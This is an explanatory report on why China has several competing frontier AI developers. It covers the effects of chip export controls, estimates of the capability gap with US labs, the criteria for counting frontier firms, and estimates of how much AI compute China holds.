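# Why China has several competing frontier AI labs instead of one pooled effort, and what that means for AI governance

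## Training compute, chip limits and the start of China's model race

Several competing companies develop China's leading AI models. Internet giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot AI all train large general-purpose models. Each company acquires its own chips, hires its own staff and decides what to build. The term "frontier developer" refers to a firm whose models are at or near the highest capability available, and only some Chinese firms meet that standard.

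Dividing China's AI development among several competing labs looks wasteful at first. A model's abilities depend heavily on how much computing power its developer can use, and American export controls keep the best chips from Chinese buyers. The labs could in principle pool their limited supply and train one larger model. The division also affects AI governance, meaning the laws, company policies and international agreements that steer how people build and use AI. A government that wants to pace AI (deliberately limit the speed of frontier development) has to deal with many labs instead of one.

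### How developers use chips

Compute means the computing power of specialised AI chips, most of them graphics processors (GPUs) from the American firm Nvidia. Its best-known use is the training run, the long computation that produces a model. The developer starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and has it predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. After each batch, an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Experiments and failed attempts before the final run also use compute, known as research compute. The finished model uses more compute each time it answers a user, a process called inference.

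In China, answering users' queries leaves AI labs little computing power for training. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that daily demand "already takes up the vast majority of our compute", according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). He said American labs have ten to a hundred times as much compute.

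Researchers measure the size of a training run by how many arithmetic operations it uses. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1, the model that made the company famous in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly a fifth of its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023. Nvidia's H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At that speed, a run of R1's size would take one H100 about 127 years, or 2,000 of them a little over three weeks. In practice it would take longer, because no run keeps its chips fully busy.

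Splitting the work this way makes the connections between chips important. In the simplest scheme, every chip holds a copy of the model and calculates parameter adjustments from its own share of the batch. The chips must then average their adjustments before starting the next batch, or the copies will diverge. The largest models do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers also cut the model into pieces, and each chip has to pass intermediate results to its neighbours many times within a single batch. If the data moves slowly, expensive chips sit idle. A developer therefore needs thousands of chips joined by a very fast network, usually on one site, and ten thousand chips scattered across ten companies' data centres are not equivalent to a single ten-thousand-chip cluster.

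Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word, depends most on fast links between chips. In post-training, developers refine the model on specialised tasks, often by having it make many attempts and reinforcing the ones that succeed. Separate groups of chips can produce those attempts, so slower links will do. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian quotes estimates by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis that pre-training's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute will fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, while post-training's share will rise from about 5% to 55%.

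To add up chips of different kinds, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one unit is the compute of one Nvidia H100. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT performs 10^15 operations a second at 8-bit precision, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. An H100 performs about twice that, so the Huawei chip counts as roughly half an H100e. The unit measures only arithmetic, although memory and links between chips can matter as much in training. Huawei's chip is fairly close to Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, in link speed, at 2 terabytes a second against 2.6, but Rubin is about 25 times faster at low-precision arithmetic.

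### The chip controls

American restrictions began with the machines that make chips. Since 2019, the US and Dutch governments have stopped the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines, from selling them to China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. In October 2022, the US also restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These limits had less effect than first expected. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, point out that Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and that Nvidia designed new ones to fit within the limits.

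Since December 2024 the United States has also banned sales to China of the very fast memory that AI chips need, and Chinese factories cannot make enough of it. 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 contain Chinese-made memory, and that the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Around the turn of 2026 the US government loosened its limits by approving sales of the H200, a stronger relative of the H100, but Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off to protect the country's own chip industry.

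The controls covered sales, which left other routes open. Chinese firms bought more than a million gaming and design cards that fall just under the limits, and smugglers brought in better chips. But firms mainly rented chips in foreign data centres, a route that a US rule narrowed in November 2026. In one case from 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia to use about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. They carried the training data in suitcases full of hard drives because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

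China still has far less compute than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The gap between the leading labs is wider than the gap between the countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American labs can use about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips rented abroad.

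### From ChatGPT to DeepSeek

Before late 2022, many Chinese leaders believed the country had largely caught up in AI because it led in facial recognition and surveillance cameras. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that November ended that belief. It came a month after the new chip controls, while the economy was growing at 3.1%, one of the slowest rates in decades. Chinese companies rushed to respond. The search company Baidu released an invitation-only chatbot in March 2023, and Moonshot AI and DeepSeek were both founded that year.

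In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and online content, published draft rules requiring AI developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and model outputs, a standard no developer could have met. Chinese scholars objected in public, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version of July 2023 was much softer. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, signed the final version second, after the CAC. Singer and Sheehan interpret this as a sign of the NDRC's growing influence, because the order of signatures on a major regulation partly reflects a ministry's weight. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which makes policy for manufacturing, telecoms and software, was one of the other five signatories.

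With workable rules in place, the number of products grew quickly. Companies filed 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024. By October 2026 the Chinese market had more than 1,100 large language models, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), though very few come from firms near the frontier.

DeepSeek was a little-known offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer when it released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced this type of model only four months earlier. DeepSeek published R1 with open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The company's claim that training had cost about $6 million drew as much attention as the model did, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. The $6 million covered only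 the final training run of V3, R1's base model, and left out the compute used in the research leading up to it.

The release restored confidence among leaders in Beijing, who invited AI founders to high-level Party meetings. Local governments and state-owned companies rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models. The government also supervised the company more closely. Provincial officials reportedly began to screen investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's management, and some employees handed in their passports. Meanwhile, venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year before. Singer and Sheehan note that a province could now build applications on a free, high-quality model and had no reason to train its own.

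### The gap in late 2026

Most estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models rely on benchmarks, which are sets of scored tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, combines nine of them in an Intelligence Index that gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general ability. When it published a new version on 27 October 2026, the American firm Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-scoring Chinese model, had 46. In November, Anthropic's next model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page, while Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47.

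The best open-weight model trailed the leader by only 3 points on the previous version of the index, so much of the jump to 12 came from the change of test. Artificial Analysis now draws 60% of the index from tasks whose questions or answers are private, which makes it much harder for developers to train on them. It also added harder scientific tasks, on which the Chinese models did badly. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% on one set of research tasks, compared with 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but it beat every American model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test.

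The measured American lead varies widely between benchmarks. On 5 October Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3%, a record low. He used LiveBench, a test of questions, puzzles and tasks on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, according to The Business Times. Later that month an updated build of V4.1 Flash scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index, 26 points behind the leader and below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5. A benchmark may have little room left to separate the strongest models when they all score in the low eighties, so the 3% is probably a poor guide to longer and harder work.

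Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which still works after individual tests have become too easy. It then measures the gap as the time since American models reached the level of the best current Chinese model. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported an Epoch AI estimate that puts Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a lag of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April.

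Estimates in months of the gap between Chinese and American models are less exact than they look. The commentator scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models in jumps, so a Chinese model almost never has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. R1, for example, scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's scale, between OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024 (136.6) and o1 of December 2024 (142.7). Counting from o1 gives a gap of one month, which is too short because R1 had not matched o1, while counting from o1-mini gives more than four months, which is too long because R1 had passed it. To avoid this problem, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend. Epoch AI finds that the frontier rose by about 14 points a year after September 2024, and at that rate R1 was just under three months behind o1.

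The national gap is also different from the gap between open and closed models. By Epoch AI's count, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, but that figure includes open models from any country.

A seven-month lag is shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains the Institute for Progress's reasoning. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, a sixteenfold advantage should give a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months for each of the four doublings. The institute estimates that Chinese labs recover about six and a half of those 13 months through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The evidence for the distillation estimate is thin and comes partly from DeepSeek's own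 experiments with R1. ChinaTalk suspects that other benefits of following behind add to it, such as buying training data months later at a fraction of the price.

These measurements cover only models that outsiders can use. Tang Jie, co-founder and chief scientist of Zhipu, argued at the January conference that the gap "may in fact be widening", because American companies have many models they have not released. ChinaTalk estimates the true American lead at about nine months. It adds two months to the measured gap because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. The two months are a personal estimate that nobody outside the companies can check, and the argument that the measured gap is too small is much more convincing than the two-month figure. Tom's Hardware also mentions nine months, but as a forecast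 of how far Chinese models could fall behind as American companies block distillation and chips abroad become harder to rent.

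## Which Chinese firms count as frontier developers

Analysts who follow the Chinese market usually name six or seven frontier developers, but the count depends on how close a firm's own models must be to the highest capability available. If only the developer of the world's best model counted, China would have none, because American companies have made every model to lead Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023. Counting every firm that has filed an AI service with the regulator would give hundreds.

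### Filings with the regulator

By the end of 2025, companies had filed 748 generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Local offices had registered another 435 apps that run on a model already in the registry. The total is a fair guide to how many AI products the Chinese public can use, because a company has to file before it launches a service that could sway public opinion. But it doesn't reliably show who builds the models, since a company can file a service that runs on someone else's model with small changes.

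*Seeking the next DeepSeek*, by the consultancy Trivium China, tried to separate serious developers from the rest by combining the generative AI filings with an older register of algorithms that produce text, images, sound or video. In April 2025 the two lists held 3,739 tools, and 971 of those had "large model" in their records. The analyst suspected that most of the 971 were lightly adjusted copies of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. Keeping only the companies that sold tools to other businesses, on the theory that this takes more advanced work, left about 650. That is still far too many to be frontier developers, and the number of filings per company doesn't identify them either. Alibaba and its affiliate Ant had 66 tools, the games company NetEase had 37 and DeepSeek had three.

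In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 records from the same two registers, up to November 2025, to find out who drives Chinese AI development. Private companies filed most of the models in every year since 2023. Among state-owned companies, the IT group Inspur had seven models, China Telecom five and China Mobile three. Trivium's figures also suggest that private companies lead, with about 22% of tools belonging to organisations that had some tie to the state.

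Qian also found that five regions (Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang) accounted for more than 80% of the records. Local governments there pay companies to file. Xuhui District in Shanghai raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, so some filings probably reflect subsidies more than new technology.

A third finding is less secure. Most leading developers spread their filings across commercial products, such as shopping tools at Alibaba and entertainment at Tencent, and Qian concluded that they were focused more on products they could sell than on racing to build the most capable general model. But the registry lists families of models, not versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, and a company could spend most of its compute on new versions of one flagship without adding a record. The registry also leaves out military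 projects, companies' internal tools and overseas products, and entries usually appear two to five months after a company applies.

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, rejects the idea that Chinese developers concentrate on applications and avoid building ever-larger models. Events in 2026 support this. DeepSeek and the delivery company Meituan both released models with 1.6 trillion parameters, several rivals passed one trillion, and MiniMax was working on a model with 2.7 trillion, according to The Standard's *China's MiniMax plans to launch giant 2.7 trillion parameter model* (2026).

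### Training a model from scratch

Pre-training is a better test than filing, because it separates firms that build models from firms that adapt them. Many companies fine-tune another developer's published weights, meaning they train them a little further, which costs far less than pre-training. *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders*, a 2025 list from the newsletter Interconnects, covers 19 labs, several of which fine-tuned other developers' weights for at least some of their models. Skywork, a Singaporean company, used to pre-train its own models but now builds on other developers' work.

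Outsiders cannot always tell which firm pre-trained a model. Critics accused Huawei of reusing Qwen models in its Pangu series without saying so. Firms also do not have to pre-train a new model for every release. Zhipu kept the same base model for GLM-5.3 and credited most of the improvement to post-training, according to the state-run Global Times article *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*.

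At least a dozen Chinese firms have pre-trained their own large models, including Baidu, Huawei and the start-up StepFun. Some had no previous business in AI. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) observe in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* that it is more common in China for companies from other industries to build fairly good language models from scratch. Pre-training a large model is therefore too broad a test for a frontier developer, because a fairly good model is still far behind the frontier.

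### Scores and training compute

One way to check which firms are near the frontier is Arena, a website where users pick the better of two anonymous answers to their question. Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings, the system used to rate chess players. No Chinese model made the top 20 of its general ranking in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came 22nd with 1,488 points, against 1,527 for the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Alibaba and Zhipu were the only other Chinese firms in the top 30.

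Under the standard Elo formula, a 39-point gap means users would prefer the Google model about 56% of the time. That is close, though Arena measures what users like, not how well a model handles long or difficult work. The top firms also vary by task. In the ranking for building web pages, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max came ninth, and the top 30 included models from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi.

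Regulators sometimes use training compute instead, because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. The European Union's AI Act applies stricter rules to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models over that threshold, four of them Chinese (one from ByteDance, two from Zhipu and one from Huawei). Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B fell short, at 7.9 × 10^24, and DeepSeek's R1 used less than half the threshold amount. The test would therefore have included Huawei but not DeepSeek, even though R1 had shaken the stock market a few months earlier.

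Many of these figures are rough because Epoch AI inferred compute from test scores when developers published no training details. The method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it overestimated the training compute of DeepSeek's V2 more than fourfold, probably because V2 was unusually efficient.

Newer models can also stay under the EU threshold. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro has 1.02 trillion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), and Xiaomi trained it on 27 trillion tokens, according to The Standard's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.5 Pro model under MIT license, topping benchmarks*. As a rule of thumb, pre-training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments to the parameters. That comes to about 6.8 × 10^24 operations (6 × 42 billion × 27 trillion), or two-thirds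 of the threshold, before any post-training.

### Six firms or seven

Published counts rely on judgement as well as measurement. Wu and colleagues at Epoch AI studied six of the Chinese AI companies they considered most notable: Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu. On its *Leading AI companies* page, Epoch AI also counted six leading Chinese firms in October 2026, when it estimated that together they earned about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue.

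Remler names at least seven Chinese frontier developers. He judges firms by how well their models answer questions and reason, how useful the models are in real work, and the technical design and compute behind them. A firm doesn't have to lead in every category, and he sets no numerical cut-offs. His main text adds Tencent to Epoch AI's six, but his summary lists Baidu instead of ByteDance. ByteDance fits better because it is among Epoch AI's six, while Baidu's November release, Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview, was a mid-sized model with 280 billion parameters.

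Ranking by usage gives a different list. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-July 2026, six of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose between models, came from the Chinese companies Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu. Alibaba and ByteDance were missing, which suggests that OpenRouter is a poor measure of firms that sell mostly through their own apps and cloud services.

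The most defensible count is seven firms, with Xiaomi and Meituan as borderline cases. Each of the seven decides for itself what to train, although some own shares in others. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Alibaba is an investor in Moonshot. Tencent backed a DeepSeek funding round of at least $12 billion in October, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026).

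The founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot have kept control. WireScreen (2026), which traces Chinese company records, reported in August that Liang Wenfeng held 81.6% of DeepSeek's Hangzhou company and Yang Zhilin held 51.8% of Moonshot's Beijing company. DeepSeek is now also partly state-owned, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, notes from the World AI Conference in Shanghai by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026).

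The start-ups earn money in different ways. Wu and colleagues report that about 70% of MiniMax's revenue in 2024 and 2025 came from consumer products, such as a companion chatbot and a video generator. Zhipu made 73.7% of its 2025 revenue by running models on its customers' own infrastructure, and its job postings list government bodies and state-owned companies as target clients.

Most of the seven publish at least some of their models' weights, but their policies change. Alibaba said in August that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a first for its top series, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. Three months later it offered a preview of Qwen4-Max by subscription only. Tencent published a preview of its Hy4 model and promised to release the weights of the finished version.

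MiniMax released its newest model, M4, on 6 December. Its founder, Yan Junjie, rated it 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power, according to Global Times' *China’s full-stack AI ecosystem matures as more models are being trained*.

| Developer | Parent or main owner | Recent model | Release | Main business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Alibaba Group | Qwen4-Max | Closed preview; many earlier models open | E-commerce, cloud computing |
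| ByteDance (Seed) | ByteDance | Doubao 2.0 (February 2026) | Doubao sold as a service; Seed-OSS models open | Social media |
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer, a hedge fund; Liang Wenfeng | V4.1-Flash | Open | AI research, model access |
| MiniMax | Independent, listed in Hong Kong | M4 | Earlier text models open, video models closed | Consumer AI apps |
| Moonshot AI | Independent; Yang Zhilin | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | Kimi chatbot, model access |
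| Tencent | Tencent | Hy4 | Preview open; final weights promised | Messaging, games |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Independent, listed in Hong Kong | GLM-5.3 | Open | Models for companies and government |
| *Borderline:* Xiaomi | Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6 Flash | V2.5 series open | Phones and other devices |
| *Borderline:* Meituan | Meituan | LongCat-2.0 | Open | Food delivery |

### Meituan, Xiaomi and the state-backed developers

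Meituan released LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, about as many as DeepSeek's flagship (Shen 2026, *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*). Meituan said it had trained the model from scratch on 50,000 Chinese-made chips (The Standard, *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*). It called LongCat-2.0 the first model with over a trillion parameters to be both trained and run on Chinese hardware at that scale, but did not name the chipmaker. Most other Chinese developers are thought to train on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones for the lighter work of inference.

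Meituan clearly qualifies on pre-training, size and computing resources. The evidence that LongCat-2.0 is near the frontier comes mostly from the company. Meituan says the model performs comparably to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then about four months old, and equals or beats GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus on some coding tests. It also says a preview version became one of the three most-used models on OpenRouter. But IT之家 lists no Meituan model among the Chinese entries in Arena's general or web-page rankings for November. Meituan has also been developing models for less time than the seven, having set up its AI team in 2023 and launched its first model late in 2025.

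Xiaomi has a slightly stronger case, because outside users' choices support it. Its models were among the most used on OpenRouter in July, and MiMo-V2.6 Flash came 30th in Arena's web-page ranking in November. In Xiaomi's own tests, MiMo-V2.5-Pro came close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at coding. According to The Decoder's *Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.5-Pro takes aim at Claude Opus*, the model took 4.3 hours to build a complete compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, and passed all 233 hidden tests. Students in the Peking University course that set the project get several weeks. Xiaomi's AI team has only about 100 people, so getting close to the frontier evidently doesn't require a large staff.

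China Telecom, a state-owned phone and internet operator, can train its own models, but nothing yet suggests that it is a frontier developer. In late November 2026 it spent three days livestreaming the computer systems behind its training run, and in early December it released Xing4.1-Preview. Global Times reports that the company pre-trained the model entirely on 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The model has 285 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as LongCat-2.0, and Global Times gives no test scores for it.

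The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, builds general-purpose models, including the InternLM language models, which it trained itself. It is best known for its InternVL models, which interpret images as well as text. The lab first built these on InternLM and later switched to Alibaba's Qwen, according to Interconnects. Much of the credit for any high InternVL3 score therefore belongs to Alibaba, and counting both organisations as frontier developers on the strength of such models would count Alibaba's pre-training twice.

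### Firms that left and firms that joined

In 2023 and 2024, six start-ups led China's attempt to build rivals to ChatGPT: Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. Investors and journalists called them the "AI tigers", while Osawa calls them the "six little dragons" in *DeepSeek's Success Contrasts With China AI Startups' Struggles*. By December 2025, several had stopped competing to build foundation models (large general models that other products run on), according to Caixin Global (2025).

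01.AI once trained models close to the scale of the leaders'. Epoch AI estimates that its Yi-Lightning model took just under the threshold of 10^25 operations to train. But since early 2025 the company has worked mainly for business customers, and Qian found that it mostly uses DeepSeek's models to build their workflows. Because its services now rely on a competitor's models, 01.AI no longer counts as a frontier developer, even if its engineers could still train frontier models.

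Baichuan turned to healthcare, though the evidence for this is thinner. The clearest account comes from a personal blog, youngju.dev (2026), which judged in May that only about four of the six tigers were still meaningfully active. Trivium's registry data fits that account, since Baichuan was among the companies that had registered medical AI tools by April 2025. StepFun is still releasing models, including Step 3.5 Flash, but appears in neither Epoch AI's six nor Remler's seven.

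The start-ups that stayed near the frontier have needed a great deal of outside money. Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan (about $680 million) in 2025 on revenue of 724 million yuan, according to Fortune. It could carry on because investors were willing to fund it, and by April its shares had risen more than 570% since its Hong Kong listing.

At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Graylin and colleagues saw signs that the field was shrinking. The exhibition featured far fewer models than a year earlier, when there were more than 100. They judged consolidation "well advanced", although regional champions remained. An exhibition is an imperfect sample because companies choose what to show, and more than 200 robotics firms took part this time. But the decline makes sense now that strong open-weight models are free to build on.

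Three months later, Osawa reported in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* that three big companies from other parts of the technology industry were developing large language models from scratch. He compared them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash. The comparisons fit miHoYo (a games studio), Xiaomi and Meituan.

miHoYo, which made the game *Genshin Impact*, plans to spend up to 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) on AI over three years, including on its own training systems and GPU clusters, according to PocketGamer.biz's *HoYoverse reportedly investing up to $14.7bn in AI over next three years* (2026). The models it released with several universities in October were much more modest. They play video games, have at most 27 billion parameters and started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5, according to IT之家's *米哈游联合清华北大等高校发布开源 GameScaling 游戏模型，覆盖 0.8B 至 27B 参数规模*. miHoYo has the money to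 become a frontier developer but has not yet shown a model that would make it one.

The two reports are compatible because they describe different kinds of company. Small developers and some start-ups have stopped training large models, while rich companies from other industries have started. The number of firms near the frontier has therefore changed much less than the number of models on the exhibition floor. In July, Goldman Sachs analysts similarly forecast "rising fragmentation" among Chinese models but thought the strong would get stronger, according to ugebrev.dk.

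Usage is already much more concentrated than development. In the third week of November, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, and DeepSeek accounted for more than half of the tokens, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*.

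## How computing power is divided among Chinese developers

No public source lists how many chips each of the seven developers can use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) has such figures for the largest American labs, but it covered no Chinese company when it launched in the autumn of 2026. The public evidence for China consists of two rough estimates of the national total, the accounts of listed companies, and news reports about particular deals and data centres. It suggests that the big internet companies have far more compute than the start-ups and that ByteDance probably has the most, but it doesn't support exact shares.

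### Owning chips, renting them and having them free for training

A developer can own chips or rent them from a cloud provider. Either way, it can only train on chips that aren't in use for something else, such as answering users. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google owns an enormous number of chips, but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, gets only some of them because Google rents many out or needs them for other products.

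Chinese developers also differ in how they get computing power. Moonshot rents the compute it trains on. DeepSeek bought a large stock of Nvidia chips before the American bans and trains its models in China, as Asia Financial's *Nvidia’s Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI* reported in late 2025. Tencent owns chips but has to divide them between its own products and its cloud customers. In 2025, when it couldn't get enough, it put its own products first. A year later it was moving more compute into rentals and paid access to models, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*.

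Even a company with many chips can have little computing power left for training, as Lin Junyang (also known as Justin Lin), then Alibaba's model chief, complained at a Beijing conference in January 2026. Mint reported that he put the chance of any Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less.

Start-ups had the same trouble in 2025. Moonshot admitted that its Kimi K2 model was painfully slow a few days after launch, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid similar problems, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*.

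### Counting the chips

In the first part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented by about the end of 2025. The total was about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, or 14% of the 20 million that Epoch AI counts worldwide. The second part gives the total as 2.7 million.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
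| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales. Nvidia sold China the A100 until October 2022, then versions of its chips with slower chip-to-chip links until October 2023, and then the much weaker H20 until April 2025. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e because each does arithmetic much more slowly than an H100. But the H20 reads its memory very quickly, and Zakaria thinks it is arguably better than an H100 at inference. The H100e total therefore understates how well these chips can run models for users.

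Zakaria used the Center for a New American Security's estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and made a new estimate of 312,000 for 2025. To do so, Zakaria gave each unknown, such as the number of chips in a shipment, a range of plausible values, had a computer draw from those ranges 200,000 times, and took the median result. The 2025 estimate was 240,000 before news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, which led to the 30% increase. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e by the end of 2025 is almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's.

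Huawei made about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e that came from Chinese chipmakers. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head was probably second, with 470,000 chips worth 70,500 H100e. These numbers are based on the makers' specifications, and it's unclear how much of the specified speed the chips deliver in practice.

Rented chips are the largest and least certain item. Zakaria used reports about known data centres, mainly a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and added a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. According to the article, Chinese labs probably can't train large models on rented chips, because signals take too long to travel between China and the data centre. That argument is weak because, as a reader pointed out under the article, the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the building during training. Asia Financial also reported that Alibaba and ByteDance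 were already training models in South-east Asia. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle than signal delay.

The range for the total is probably too wide. Its ends are almost exactly the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends in the table, so the true total would reach either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction.

Official statistics give a rough check on the number of chips inside China. A ChinaTalk reader cited a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI compute at 1,590 exaflops (one exaflop is 10^18 operations a second) at the end of 2025. If the government counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, that equals about 1.6 million H100e, compared with a total of 1.8 million for Zakaria's three categories of chips inside China. By the end of September 2026,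 the official figure had reached 2,592 exaflops, according to Global Times, or about 2.6 million H100e on the same assumption.

### Counting the work

In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino started from the work that Chinese chips do and asked how many chips it would take. Corvino had not seen Zakaria's result. The calculation has four steps:

1. Inference of all kinds keeps about 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. The largest item is 50,000 for companies that use AI models in their own software. Another 30,000 recommend videos and products, and 45,000 go to surveillance, military and industrial systems, the figure Corvino trusts least.
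2. Chips that serve users are idle part of the time, for example at night. Corvino assumes they are busy 55% of the time, so the country needs 237,000 ÷ 0.55, or about 431,000.
3. Training needs another 128,000, which brings the total to about 558,000.
4. Many more chips are in transit, in new data centres that aren't fully running, or in reserve. Corvino assumes that 20% of the country's chips are working at any moment, and 558,000 ÷ 0.2 gives 2.8 million.

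The last step counts idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips that are working but applies it to the 558,000, which already includes chips sitting idle between requests and between training runs. The chips at work are the 237,000 for inference plus about 34,000 for training, averaged over the year. Dividing their sum by 20% gives only 1.4 million. The close match between the two ChinaTalk totals is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

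Even without that correction, the total depends mostly on the 20% figure. It would be 5.6 million H100e at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%, an average change of 186,000 per percentage point.

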